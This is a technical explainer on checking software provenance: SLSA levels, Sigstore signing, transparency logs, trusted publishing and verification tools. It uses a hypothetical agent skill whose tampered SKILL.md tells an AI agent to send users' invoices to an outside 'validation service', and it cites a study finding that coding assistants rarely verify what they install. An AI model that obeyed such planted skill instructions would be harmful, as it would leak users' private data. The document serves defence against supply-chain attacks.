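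| `builder.id` | Platform | Only by getting past controls that may be weak | No |
| `metadata` | Build steps or platform | Yes, if the build steps supply it | SLSA's text is unclear |

The entries are unclear because of a cross-reference in SLSA. SLSA requires a Level 3 platform to generate or verify every field, but it also allows the exceptions from Level 2, which include optional fields. Platforms should also document any field they do not verify. Until the specification is clarified, a careful user should read that documentation before relying on the list of dependencies.

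### Signing with a long-lived key

In the traditional method, example-org signs every release with the same private key for years. This needs no outside service and suits a company that does not want to reveal its releases in a public log.

Managing the key is difficult. If example-org stores it where the release workflow can read it, any code in that workflow can steal it and later sign anything, on any machine. The theft may go unnoticed, because a signature made with a stolen key looks like any other. Once example-org finds out, it has to distribute a new public key and convince users that the announcement does not come from the attacker. Users face a similar problem at the start, when they have to find the public key and check that it belongs to example-org.

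SLSA recommends signing methods that make a stolen key easier to detect and replace, such as those that use public logs.

### Signing through Sigstore

Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with an identity that the signer already has, such as a GitHub workflow or a Google account. The Open Source Security Foundation backs the project, which runs its public service without profit. For invoice-reader, signing works as follows:

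1. A signing program in the release workflow, such as Sigstore's cosign, creates a new key pair in memory.
2. The workflow requests an identity token from GitHub. GitHub signs the token, which identifies the workflow and specifies Sigstore as the intended recipient.
3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that ties this public key to this workflow. The certificate soon expires.
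4. The program signs the attestation with the private key and then destroys the key. Sigstore never receives it.
5. The program sends the digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which adds an entry and returns proof that it did so.

The workflow can then publish the envelope together with the certificate and the log proof, in a single file that Sigstore calls a bundle.

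By the time anybody installs invoice-reader, the certificate will have expired, so the user needs evidence that the workflow signed while the certificate was still valid. Rekor used to supply the time itself, and Sigstore acknowledges in its *Security model* that Rekor's operator could fake times within short windows. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, a separate timestamp authority signs the time in the second version of Rekor. This divides the trust between two services. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that will not sign for the new log unless it has a timestamp authority.

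SLSA describes the build platform as the signer of provenance, but Sigstore's certificate names a workflow. If example-org's own release job requests the identity token, malicious code in that job may be able to steal the token, or request another, and sign provenance that it wrote itself. Developers on GitHub therefore need a shared workflow for Build Level 3. The shared workflow signs in a separate job that example-org's build steps cannot reach, and the certificate names the shared workflow. SLSA's sample configuration for checkers lists one such workflow by that name, with Level 3 as its maximum trusted level.

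Fulcio accepts a valid token as sufficient proof of identity. Whoever controls the workflow, or GitHub's token service, can therefore sign as example-org. Users also have to trust Sigstore's keys, which they receive through a root of trust that five people from different companies and universities manage. An attacker who took over Fulcio could issue certificates in anyone's name, but would have to leave evidence in a public certificate log, because clients must reject certificates that do not appear there.

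### What the log proves, and why someone must watch it

Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree. It computes a digest for each entry, then a digest for each pair of those digests, and continues until a single digest represents the whole log. Rekor signs that top digest. Each round of pairing halves the number of digests, so a million entries take about 20 rounds, and a proof that invoice-reader's entry is among them needs only about 20 digests. The checker combines these with the digest of the entry and compares the result with the signed top digest.

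If Rekor's operator altered or removed an old entry, the top digest would change, and anyone who had kept an earlier digest could prove that the operator had rewritten the log. But the operator might show one version of the log to a victim and another to everyone else, and each version would be consistent on its own. Witnessing addresses this by having independent parties confirm that they all see the same log. Sources differ on whether witnessing is already in place. Sigstore promised it "soon" when announcing the new Rekor, while NVIDIA lists it as a feature.

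A log entry proves only that someone signed under an identity and that the log recorded it, not that the identity's owner intended the signature or that the provenance is true. If an attacker steals a token from example-org's workflow and signs a fake invoice-reader 1.4.1, Rekor will accept the entry and a user's checker will report it as valid. The log helps only because it keeps a permanent public record of the fake signing, which example-org can notice if it checks the log.

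Sigstore's documentation is inconsistent about whether anyone will monitor its logs. In its account of keyless signing, Sigstore assumes that "the signer will be monitoring the log", while its *Security model* warns that misbehaviour by Rekor or Fulcio might go undetected if nobody else monitors them. The warning is more realistic, since neither service requires signers to monitor anything, and a small project may not know that it should.

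Projects can use rekor-monitor to watch the log. Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* describes an automated hourly job that checks that the log is consistent and can open an issue in the project's repository. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (December 2025) described work to prepare rekor-monitor for production, including support for the new version of Rekor. That version no longer has a search index, according to NVIDIA, so a project cannot query it for every entry under its own name. A monitor has to read through the log instead, although the new storage format makes bulk reading efficient.

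An alert arrives after the signature, and some users may have installed the fake release by then. Monitoring is also much less useful against a hijacked pipeline. If malicious code gets into a release that example-org intended to make, the log will show one new signature at the expected time, just as it would for a clean release.

The log is public and permanent, so anyone can see the email address of a developer who signs by hand with a Google account, and it can't be removed.

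### Trusted publishing

Software releases also use identity tokens for trusted publishing, which people easily confuse with provenance. Traditionally, a workflow needed a password or a long-lived token to upload a package, and anyone who stole it could publish under the project's name. With trusted publishing, the registry accepts uploads from a workflow that the project has named in advance.

PyPI, for example, lets a project's owner register a GitHub repository and the file name of a workflow in it. When the workflow runs, it requests an identity token from GitHub that names PyPI as the recipient. PyPI checks GitHub's signature, compares the repository and workflow with the registered ones, and returns an upload token that works for that project and soon expires. The project no longer has to store a password that an attacker could steal and use months later, but an attacker who can run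 code in the workflow can still upload.

Trusted publishing controls who may upload a file, whereas provenance describes how the file was built. Suppose example-org publishes invoice-reader on a registry that uses trusted publishing, and its release workflow downloads a finished archive from a website and uploads it unchanged. The registry accepts the upload because it came from the right workflow. Conversely, example-org could build the archive with full provenance and then upload it by hand with a password.

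With trusted publishing, the registry makes its decision once, at upload, and the user has to trust that decision. If someone later alters a copy on a mirror, trusted publishing gives the user no way to notice. Signed provenance can accompany the file, and anyone can check it against the copy they received.

A workflow that uses both methods in the same release needs one identity token for the registry and another for Sigstore, because Sigstore accepts only tokens that specify it as a recipient. Trusted publishing does not apply to a skill that users copy straight from a repository, because nobody uploads it to a registry.

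### Provenance, plain signatures and bills of materials

An attestation includes the claim being signed, so example-org can sign different claims with the same keys. With a plain signature on the archive, users have to know in advance what the signature means.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. SPDX and CycloneDX are two common formats. An SBOM is most useful when researchers find a flaw in a library, because a company can search its SBOMs for every product that includes that library.

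An SBOM for invoice-reader could list the PDF library and its version. The provenance omits the library but might list the tool that packed the archive, which an SBOM of the finished skill would normally leave out. SLSA compares an SBOM to the ingredient label on food and its own framework to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label credible. The comparison is fair for tampering, but a skill protected from tampering can still have an incomplete SBOM.

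Developers can put an SBOM into a signed in-toto statement as its predicate. The signature shows who issued the SBOM and makes later changes detectable.

Neither provenance nor an SBOM records how the source code was written. If a coding agent added a sentence to SKILL.md, the provenance would identify the commit but not the agent, the model or the instructions the agent received. Kainan and Hershman of the software company JFrog propose an in-toto predicate that links a commit to the agent sessions that contributed to it and to the models and tools used in those sessions. Their paper describes the design but reports no results from using it.

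### Verification summary attestations

A verification summary attestation (VSA) is a checker's signed statement that an artifact it examined met a stated level or policy. Unlike provenance, which comes from the build, a VSA comes from whoever checked the evidence afterwards. VSAs also report a repository's Source Level.

Suppose that a company's finance staff use invoice-reader. Its security team checks the provenance once and signs a VSA, and each laptop then has to trust only the team's key. The VSA identifies the archive by digest and includes the following information:

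- the checker's identity and the policy it applied
- the address from which users should fetch the archive
- the result, which is either PASSED or FAILED
- the level it verified, such as SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_2

It may also list the attestations that the team examined.

A publisher can use a VSA to keep its build process confidential, for example to avoid naming a supplier or revealing that a release fixes a flaw that is still secret. Users see the checker's conclusion but cannot examine the evidence behind it. The VSA offers no protection if an attacker takes over the checker or a dishonest employee runs it.

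A VSA can also report how many of an artifact's dependencies reached each level. SLSA's sample has five at Build Level 3, seven at Level 2 and one at Level 1. An empty list means that the artifact has no dependencies, while a missing list means that the checker makes no claim about them. Because the VSA gives only counts, a user needs other records to find out which dependency is weakest.

A PASSED result means only that the artifact met the checker's policy. A checker can pass an artifact and mark its level as unevaluated, which SLSA compares to traditional code signing. SLSA recommends recording the policy's digest, because otherwise a user may not know which version of the policy the checker applied. Recording the time of the check is also optional. If researchers discover on Friday that the PDF library is malicious, a VSA from Thursday will still have a valid signature, and without a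 recorded time, a user may not be able to tell that the check came before the discovery.

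## How is an attestation checked before installation?

Before installing invoice-reader, a user can have a program compare the archive with its attestation. The user or somebody they trust must first prepare two lists for the program: the signers it accepts (the roots of trust) and the values that provenance for invoice-reader must contain (the expectations).

The roots of trust are usually the same for every package. SLSA describes them as a map from a signer and a `builder.id` to the highest Build Level the checker will credit, whatever level the platform claims. An entry for Sigstore replaces a fixed key with the Sigstore instance whose certificates the checker accepts and a pattern that the workflow's name must match.

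Expectations belong to one package name. For invoice-reader, the two lists might look like this:

```
Roots of trust
  signer       any GitHub workflow with a Sigstore certificate
  builder.id   GitHub-hosted machine
  level        at most Build Level 2

Expectations for invoice-reader
  builder              GitHub-hosted machine
  source repository    example-org/skills
  buildType            GitHub Actions workflow, version 1
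  externalParameters   repository = example-org/skills
                       ref        = refs/tags/v + requested version
                       path       = .github/workflows/release.yml
                       no others
```

### The procedure

With a minimum level added, SLSA's recommended checks amount to this algorithm:

```
1. Verify the envelope's signature.
   Reject unless a signer in the roots of trust made it.
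2. Compute the artifact's digest.
   Reject unless it matches the subject.
3. Reject unless the predicateType is SLSA provenance.
4. Look up the signer and builder.id together in the roots of trust.
   If the pair is missing, the level is 1.
   Reject if the level is below the user's minimum.
5. Reject unless the builder is the expected one.
6. Reject unless the source repository is the expected one.
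7. Reject unless the buildType is the expected one.
8. For each external parameter:
   reject if the expectations do not list it;
   reject if they do not allow its value.
9. Optionally, check the dependencies in the same way.
10. Accept.
```

The minimum in step 4 matters when a trusted signer uses another platform's `builder.id`. If a small build service signed provenance that listed GitHub's `builder.id`, that ID would satisfy step 5. But the map has no entry pairing that signer with that ID, so the provenance counts as Level 1, and a user who requires Level 2 rejects it.

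Step 6 can fail in a similar way. At Build Level 2, an attacker might be able to run a build in evil/skills and sign provenance that names example-org/skills. The Sigstore certificate would still name evil/skills, because its contents come from GitHub's identity token. A careful checker therefore compares the expected repository with both the certificate and the provenance.

For step 8, the expectations may allow a range of values, or any value, if every allowed value is safe. According to SLSA, difficulty writing sensible expectations is a sign that the build type records too much detail, such as a list of commands that changes with every build.

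Few users can follow step 9 far down the chain of dependencies, because at some point provenance is missing. According to SLSA, checkers will probably need exceptions or a rule for where to stop. A verification summary attestation can save work. As SLSA's *Verification summary* explains, a checker can match a dependency's digest to an existing summary and use the level recorded there.

### Six copies of invoice-reader 1.4.0

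Suppose six archives named invoice-reader-1.4.0.zip are in circulation, each with an attestation. Only one is genuine, and in the other five, SKILL.md contains an instruction to send the user's invoices to a "validation service".

| Copy | How it came about | Where the check rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Example-org's workflow built it from the v1.4.0 tag | Nowhere |
| Altered after the build | The operator of a mirror edited SKILL.md in the finished archive | Step 2, digest |
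| Built from a fork | An attacker copied the repository to evil/skills, edited SKILL.md and built it on GitHub | Step 6, source repository |
| Built on a laptop | An attacker packed the archive at home and signed the provenance with a personal key | Step 1, signature |
| Built with an undeclared parameter | An attacker who can start example-org's builds used an extra input to replace SKILL.md | Step 8, external parameters, if the provenance records the input |
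| Built by a hijacked pipeline | An attacker's code ran inside example-org's release workflow and edited SKILL.md before the packing step | Nowhere |

If the mirror's operator also edits the digest in the attestation, the signature no longer verifies and step 1 rejects the copy instead. The attacker with the laptop could instead connect it to GitHub as a self-hosted machine. GitHub would then issue a genuine identity token, but accurate provenance would give a different `builder.id`, so steps 4 and 5 would reject the attacker's archive. They would also reject a harmless archive that example-org's own maintainer built on a self-hosted machine.

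The undeclared parameter is harder to catch because provenance at Build Level 2 may omit it. If it is omitted, step 8 has nothing to reject and the malicious copy passes.

The hijacked copy passes every step even with complete provenance. It comes from the right repository, tag, workflow and platform, and the digest matches because GitHub attested the archive after the attacker's code had changed it. SLSA's advice on expectations assumes an attacker who can start builds and upload packages but cannot write to the source repository or get inside a trusted system. An independent rebuild would expose this particular copy, but that is a separate check that few installers perform.

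### Why a valid attestation is not enough

The forked copy has a valid attestation, with a genuine signature, a matching digest and accurate provenance. A checker that checks only whether the attestation is valid will therefore accept malware from an unknown publisher.

Until February 2025, GitHub's `gh attestation verify` command succeeded if it found any attestation associated with the artifact, so a signed list of components could pass in place of provenance. GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025) announced that the command would look for provenance unless the user asked for another type of attestation.

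GitHub also made the result "monotonic", meaning that one good attestation is enough and adding a bad one cannot turn a pass into a failure. Otherwise, anyone who could attach a malformed attestation could block a legitimate release. The drawback is that example-org cannot withdraw a malicious release by attaching a warning to it, so users have to learn about the problem some other way.

On npm's website, a green check mark beside the version number shows that the publisher supplied provenance. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, users can click on it to see the commit, the workflow file and a link to the build. They then have to decide whether these are the right ones. A demonstration workflow in npm's technical notes has a verification step labelled "TODO: Verify source identity", so it leaves out the comparison that would reject the forked copy.

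### Where expectations come from

A user who has never seen invoice-reader has no obvious way to know that it should come from example-org/skills. SLSA describes three ways to determine the expected source.

Under trust on first use, the checker accepts the first version it sees and compares the provenance of each later version with it. This needs no cooperation from the publisher. If someone has used invoice-reader for months and an update arrives from evil/skills, the checker raises an alert. But if the user's first copy was an imitation, later imitations from the same source will pass and the genuine skill will raise an alert.

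The checker also has to keep a record of what earlier attestations contained. A build server that starts every job with an empty disk loses that record, so it treats each attestation as the first one, unless somebody stores the record with the project. Honest publishers also trigger alerts, for instance when they rename a workflow. SLSA suggests rules for ignoring harmless changes, but an attacker can exploit a rule that is too loose. For example, if the checker ignores a change of branch, the attacker can build from a branch that nobody reviews.

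The publisher can instead declare the expectations. Example-org would tell the registry, or its users directly, that invoice-reader always comes from example-org/skills. This protects new users as well, but an attacker who takes over example-org's registry account could change the declaration to allow a fork and then release a build from that fork, which would pass every step.

An early draft of SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* suggests defences against this. The registry could require two people from the publisher to approve a change, which is impossible for a skill with one maintainer. It could ask users to approve the change, as they do when a server they log in to has a new key, but many will click through without reading. It could also forbid changes, but then a project could never move.

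npm has a check that resembles a declaration but is weaker. When a publisher uploads a package with provenance, the registry compares the repository named in package.json, the package's metadata file, with the one in the signing certificate. This stops a publisher from claiming somebody else's repository. But package.json arrives in the same upload. An attacker who has stolen the right to upload could build from evil/skills, write "evil/skills" in package.json, and pass the comparison.

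In Go, a package's name is the location of its source, so nobody has to declare the location separately. All the other settings are in the repository. An attacker has to take over the repository or trick the user into typing a different location, such as examp1e-org/skills. If the host allows it, an attacker could also register an abandoned account name. A publisher who moves to another host loses the package's name.

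For skills, the source location is probably the best of these options, because people who install a skill directly from GitHub already type the repository's name and can see what they are trusting. Checking the source location would not catch the hijacked copy, which comes from that same location.

### Registry, user or monitor

SLSA recommends that registries check provenance at upload whenever possible, because a single check then protects everybody who downloads the package. When a package arrives with provenance, npm's registry confirms that:

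- a supported build service ran the build on a cloud-hosted machine, from a public repository
- the provenance agrees with the signing certificate
- Sigstore's log contains the signature
- the package's name, version and SHA-512 digest match the subject
- the repository in package.json matches the certificate

The second check is necessary because npm's command-line tool writes the provenance during the build, when other build steps can tamper with it. If everything matches, the registry signs a statement that it accepted the package and also records the statement in the public log.

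A check at upload does not protect users if an attacker later takes over the registry or alters a copy on a mirror. A check on the user's machine covers both cases, but it requires a suitable tool and a reliable set of expectations. If the expectations come from the registry, whoever controls the registry can change them together with the package.

The user must also install the same bytes that passed the check. If a program checks invoice-reader 1.4.0 and the installer then downloads it again by name, an attacker can swap the file in between. Users of SLSA's own tool, slsa-verifier, are told to identify container images by digest because the publisher or an attacker can move a tag to a different image.

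A monitor is a service that continuously checks many packages and publishes the results, so users can query it without running their own checker. Unlike log monitors, which look for unexpected signatures, it examines the packages themselves. SLSA recommends that it also publish its expectations so that others can find mistakes in them. But a monitor usually finds a bad package after its release, so an agent that installed the forked invoice-reader an hour before the monitor reported it may already have sent the invoices. SLSA also warns that monitoring is of limited benefit unless a person or program acts on the findings.

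The user should make the final check where practical, even if the registry has already made one, because only the user's machine has the file that is about to run.

### What the tools check by default

No common tool performs the whole algorithm unless the user asks for it.

| Tool | What the user must supply | What it checks by default | What it leaves out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| slsa-verifier | The provenance and the source repository | Signature, digest, builder and repository | Branch, tag and workflow inputs |
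| cosign verify-attestation | The signer's identity and the service that vouches for it, or a public key | Signature, identity, digest and log entry | Whether the claim is SLSA provenance, and the fields inside it |
| gh attestation verify | The repository or its owner | Signature, digest, claim type and repository or owner | Tag, commit, particular workflow, and whether the machine was self-hosted |
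| npm audit signatures | Nothing, but the packages must already be installed | Registry's signature; any provenance's signature, package name, version and digest | The expected source repository |

For invoice-reader, the simplest GitHub command is:

```
gh attestation verify invoice-reader-1.4.0.zip --repo example-org/skills
```

This rejects the altered and forked copies and the one with a personal signature. It would also accept the genuine 1.3.0 archive under the new file name. If the user supplies only the owner, the command accepts a build from any of example-org's repositories. ManKier's *gh-attestation-verify*, a copy of GitHub's July 2026 manual, recommends checking the workflow as well. A stricter command would be:

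```
gh attestation verify invoice-reader-1.4.0.zip \
  --repo example-org/skills \
  --signer-workflow example-org/skills/.github/workflows/release.yml \
  --source-ref refs/tags/v1.4.0 \
  --deny-self-hosted-runners
```

Even this check accepts the copy with the undeclared parameter. Engineer in Tokyo's *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations*, which describes the feature's beta version, explains that the command compares the user's values with the signing certificate and does not need to read the provenance. Build steps cannot alter the certificate, so the check is hard to fool. But the certificate does not contain the inputs that a user entered when starting the workflow, so an attacker could use one without leaving a trace in the certificate.

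According to the July 2026 manual, the command can partly remedy this by outputting the verified provenance for a separate policy program to examine. The manual warns that an attacker inside the workflow may have falsified the provenance, and it recommends preventing this with a shared workflow like those that reach Build Level 3.

In a discussion on GitHub, maintainers of SLSA's build tools doubted that many users would check such inputs, though they considered the record necessary for investigating an incident. For a small skill, a simpler solution is for Example-org to write release.yml so that it takes no inputs.

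Users of cosign, Sigstore's general signing tool, must provide more information. Unless they supply a public key, they must specify the identity they expect and the service that issued it, according to Debian's *cosign_verify.md*. They must also specify provenance as the claim type, because the default in Sigstore's *cosign verify-attestation* is "custom". They need a separate policy file to check any field inside the provenance.

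The expected identity can easily be too broad. Sigstore's *cosign Verification of npm Provenance, GitHub Artifact Attestations, and Homebrew Provenance* includes an example for the npm package semver whose pattern ends just after the workflow's file name, so it matches that workflow on any branch. An attacker who could push a branch, but not change the protected main branch, could edit the workflow on their own branch and sign with a matching identity. The Homebrew example on the same page avoids this by naming the branch.

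The npm command requires the least effort but checks less. It compares the installed packages with their signatures and attestations, but has no documented option for specifying the repository the user expects. If an attacker managed to publish the forked invoice-reader on npm, the command would report valid provenance. It also runs after installation, when a malicious package may already have run its installation script.

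The slsa-verifier tool comes closest to SLSA's algorithm because it requires the user to specify the source repository and it checks the builder. Its support for npm packages was still experimental in version 2.5.1. Stackable, a company that distributes data-processing software, recommends it for checking its 2026 releases. However, the tool's maintenance is a concern. Chainguard, which sells hardened container images, reported in a security notice that its copy of slsa-verifier contained reachable code affected by a flaw. Fixing this would have required Chainguard to patch the verification logic itself, so it decided to wait for a new release.

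Checkers can have security flaws too. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-39395* describes a flaw that could make a cosign command print "Verified OK" for an attestation with the wrong claim type. Docker's *GHSA-fx35-mq7g-6g98* describes a more serious one. If an attacker put a bare public key where an old-format bundle should have had a certificate, cosign used that key and ignored the identity the user had asked for. The attacker could then sign a file with any key and pass the check. Sigstore's developers have fixed both flaws, the second in versions 3.1.3 and 2.6.5, so users need to keep the checker up to date.

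### When provenance is missing or the log is out of reach

An attacker who cannot forge provenance for invoice-reader can distribute a copy that has no provenance. The algorithm stops this only if the user's expectations require provenance for invoice-reader. A checker that shows a warning and continues is easy to bypass.

Most open-source projects do not publish provenance yet, so rejecting every package without it is rarely possible. A workable rule is to require provenance from any package that has had it before, and to keep a short list of exceptions. For each exception, a reviewer can approve one version and record its digest, so that a different file will fail the check.

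npm's documentation is confusing on this point. *Viewing package provenance* says that `npm audit signatures` returns an error for missing signatures or attestations. npm's *Verifying registry signatures* mentions the error only for missing registry signatures, which npm itself adds to packages. A user who needs provenance for every package should compare the number of verified attestations with the number of packages, rather than rely on the absence of an error.

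The provenance signature stays valid after a publisher deletes the source repository or makes it private, but npm's website shows an error when it cannot find the linked commit or repository.

An unreachable log usually causes less trouble, because the bundle can carry the evidence. Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* explains that the log returns a signed promise to include each entry, which a checker can verify with the log's public key without contacting the log. Cosign v3 by default uses bundles suited to offline checking, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*. The user also needs a recent copy of Sigstore's trusted keys, because a machine with an outdated copy may reject new signatures after Sigstore changes a key, or keep trusting a key that an attacker has stolen.

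GitHub's command normally downloads the attestation from GitHub, but it can read a saved bundle instead. For private repositories, GitHub runs its own Sigstore instance without a transparency log, and a signed timestamp shows when the workflow signed the attestation.

For machines without a network connection, Chainguard tells its customers to check the signer's identity but skip the log. This still rejects a signature from the wrong workflow, but the user can no longer rely on the log for the time of signing or a public record of it. Copying the complete bundle to the machine is safer. If the bundle has no log proof and the log does not respond, the checker should refuse to install the skill. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the log check by blocking the connection.

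## Do publishers supply provenance, and do users check it?

Most packages still come without provenance, and few users appear to check it where it exists. Estimates of how common provenance is depend heavily on what researchers count. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, looked up the latest release of each package on npm, PyPI, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, sampled npm packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. PyPI (2025) counted the files that projects uploaded during the year, and *Unlocking Reproducibility* (2025) examined artifacts from Maven (for Java).

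| Registry | What the share is a share of | Share with provenance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm, PyPI, crates.io, RubyGems | All packages, by latest release | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry | Solarin and colleagues |
| npm | Popular packages with regular releases | 51.4% | Santos-Grueiro |
| npm | Randomly drawn packages with regular releases | 25.9% | Santos-Grueiro |
| PyPI | Files uploaded in 2025 | 17% | PyPI |
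| Maven | 1,198 artifacts | 0.17% (two artifacts) | *Unlocking Reproducibility* |

For an unfamiliar package, the first row is the best guide because it includes neglected packages. It slightly overstates attestation on crates.io, where it counts records of trusted publishing, which are not signed attestations. The 25.9% leaves out most of npm because it covers only packages that release often enough, and in one of Santos-Grueiro's samples only 13.7% of the random candidates did. PyPI's figure counts files, so a project that releases daily weighs far more than one that releases yearly.

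Even the low figures are an improvement on earlier ones. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies from before 2025 found signed releases for at most 0.5% of packages on npm and PyPI. The main change since then is that publishers no longer have to ask for provenance. PyPI projects that use trusted publishing and the standard GitHub upload action produce attestations by default (Sigstore), and npm's trusted publishing has generated provenance automatically since July 2025 (GitHub, 2025). Adoption therefore depends largely on how many projects switch to trusted publishing. More than 50,000 PyPI projects had done so by the end of 2025.

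Provenance is also less complete than a user might expect. When Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild packages from source, taking the commit from the provenance instead of guessing it raised the share of successful matches by at most 3.6 percentage points. Provenance usually omits the versions of the build tools, for example, and sometimes it records the wrong commit. If the release workflow for invoice-reader writes the new version number into SKILL.md, commits that change and then packs the directory, the provenance may record the commit that started the workflow instead of the one that was packed. The researchers found this cause in 11 of 134 mismatched packages.

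### Why publishers struggle with SLSA

*Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues, 2024) examines what developers complained about in SLSA's early years. The researchers collected 1,523 issues mentioning SLSA from 233 GitHub repositories, dating from June 2021 to September 2023. They sorted the issues with a topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, and coded 179 of them by hand.

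About 900 issues fell into groups about generating provenance and maintaining the tools. One developer had tried several ways of giving the provenance generator the artifact's location and was still guessing. Another 357 issues concerned unclear terms and documentation, and 219 concerned requirements that projects found hard to meet, such as verification and two-person review. The remaining 46 were about whether SLSA was relevant at all. These counts are rough because they come from the topic model. The study also covers only repositories that belonged to the SLSA project or used its tools, so it misses everyone who looked at SLSA and decided against it.

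Some of these findings are now out of date. Two-person review now belongs to the separate Source track, so a project can reach any Build Level without it, and publishers on npm and PyPI can get provenance without setting up a generator. But many participants at an industry summit in September 2025 still did not know how to interpret the levels, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026). They also had trouble checking provenance at scale, because there are so many records and companies keep artifacts for many years. Participants in a government summit in July 2025 wanted simpler attestations and a policy language for combining their claims, as *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports. One of them knew of companies that released projects as open source just to avoid providing attestations.

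A producer typically declares its own SLSA level. Participants in the 2024 industry summit warned that these declarations can be misleading or fabricated (*S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, 2025).

Even companies that specialise in security have gaps in their software supply chain security. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) draws on 61 interviews about 73 tasks at nine such companies. Training was the most widely adopted practice, while tasks that protect build infrastructure were less widely adopted.

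The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, reports that a mismatched address or misplaced capital letter can silently break provenance on npm, and that maintainers, some of whom oversee hundreds of packages, have to set up trusted publishing separately for each one. The foundation also objected that a package could still accept uploads made with an old-style token after switching to trusted publishing. npm now lets a package refuse such uploads. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents and found that this setting would have stopped all 20 that attackers published with only a stolen token, but none of the other 21, because those attackers controlled the maintainer's account and could change the setting.

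### Who checks

npm checks provenance when somebody runs `npm audit signatures`, not as part of an ordinary installation. PyPI verifies attestations at upload and rejects any that fail, a rule it adopted after finding that many of the older PGP signatures on its packages were impossible to verify (PyPI, 2024). That keeps bad attestations out of the registry, but it does not stop a publisher from uploading a file with none.

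The closest thing to an automatic check is a setting in pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages. The "no-downgrade" setting, available since November 2025, refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. It ranks a trusted publisher highest, then provenance, then no evidence. The setting is off by default. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on.

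The best evidence on why professionals do not check signatures comes from an older study, in which Kalu and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations, recruited partly through the organisers of a large software conference. All 18 signed their final products, but only three verified signatures on other people's software, mainly commercial products. The rest saw little point, because open-source packages were rarely signed and an unfamiliar signer's name gave them no reason to trust the code. Instead, they scanned dependencies for flaws, rebuilt them from source or kept reviewed copies. Signatures within their own teams got little more attention. One engineer said, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen." Another had never known a customer to verify the signatures on the company's container images.

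The interviewees were experts, so ordinary development teams probably check even less. Their most common complaint was managing keys, which Sigstore has since made unnecessary for many publishers. Their doubts about unfamiliar signers apply equally to provenance from an unknown repository.

AI coding assistants, which now install software for many developers, also rarely check provenance. In the preregistered study *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked assistants to install copies of six research programs. Some copies contained an attestation, a signed release, a list of components or a statement of the project's official channels, and one version had all four. Others had a signature or attestation from the wrong signer. In 384 of the 1,920 trials, the copies were unmodified and served as controls.

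Before deciding whether to install, the assistants opened any of this evidence in only nine trials, all of them with Claude Sonnet 5. They never ran a command to verify it, so they had no way to notice a wrong signer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looked at the evidence in two trials, but only after it had run the installation, and a small open model never looked. In a smaller test, three stronger models looked at the evidence in one of 194 trials.

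Unlike in everyday use, the assistants in the trials installed from a local copy, not a registry, and had no network connection, which ruled out any check that contacts a server. Half of the trials included an approval step, but a script approved everything, so the study does not show what a careful person would have refused. It does show that placing an attestation next to the software has almost no effect. Shan concludes that the program that runs the assistant should do the checking. That seems right for skills too, because an agent that installs invoice-reader should not have to remember to verify it.

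### The Axios compromise

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests with over 100 million downloads a week. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces much of the post-mortem by the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. About two weeks before the malicious releases, the attackers approached Saayman, posing as the founder of a real company. They invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting, where he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The "update" he installed gave them remote control of the computer and access to his npm credentials.

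The attackers published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and 0.30.4 at around 01:00. Both versions added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, which installed a remote-access program on the user's computer. People outside the project noticed at around 01:00 and filed reports, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another maintainer contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15.

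The registry's records showed that something was wrong with 1.14.1. The project had published 1.14.0 from GitHub Actions through trusted publishing, but 1.14.1 came directly from Saayman's account with no trusted publisher, and the account's email address had changed (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026, *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*). Trend Micro adds that the axios repository contained no commit, tag or release for either malicious version. Requiring provenance from the axios repository and the matching tag would have blocked 1.14.1, as would pnpm's no-downgrade setting. Running `npm audit signatures` after installation would have been too late.

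Adventures in Nodeland, a developer's blog, objects that provenance would not have helped, because an attacker with the maintainer's full access could have produced a release with the right identity. The objection is wrong about this attack, since the 1.x versions did use trusted publishing and the attackers bypassed it, but it is a fair warning about the next one. The attackers controlled the npm account, so they could have registered a different trusted publisher and passed pnpm's rule, which checks that evidence is present but not which repository it names. An expectation that names the axios repository would still have caught them. They also had Saayman's GitHub access and might have run the project's real workflow, but that would have left a public commit and build record, where somebody could have found the new dependency sooner.

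The evidence was much weaker for 0.30.4. The project still published its older 0.x versions with a long-lived token, so the maintainers' own 0.30.3 had no provenance either. Anyone who compared 0.30.4 only with 0.30.3 would have seen the same account name and no provenance on either release. pnpm's rule would have blocked 0.30.4, because it compares each release with every earlier stable one, including those in the 1.x line. It would have blocked the harmless 0.30.3 for the same reason.

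### When missing provenance is a warning

Most packages lack provenance, so its absence is a warning only for a package that used to have it. If every version of invoice-reader up to 1.3.0 had provenance and 1.4.0 has none, either a maintainer published it by hand or someone bypassed the usual workflow.

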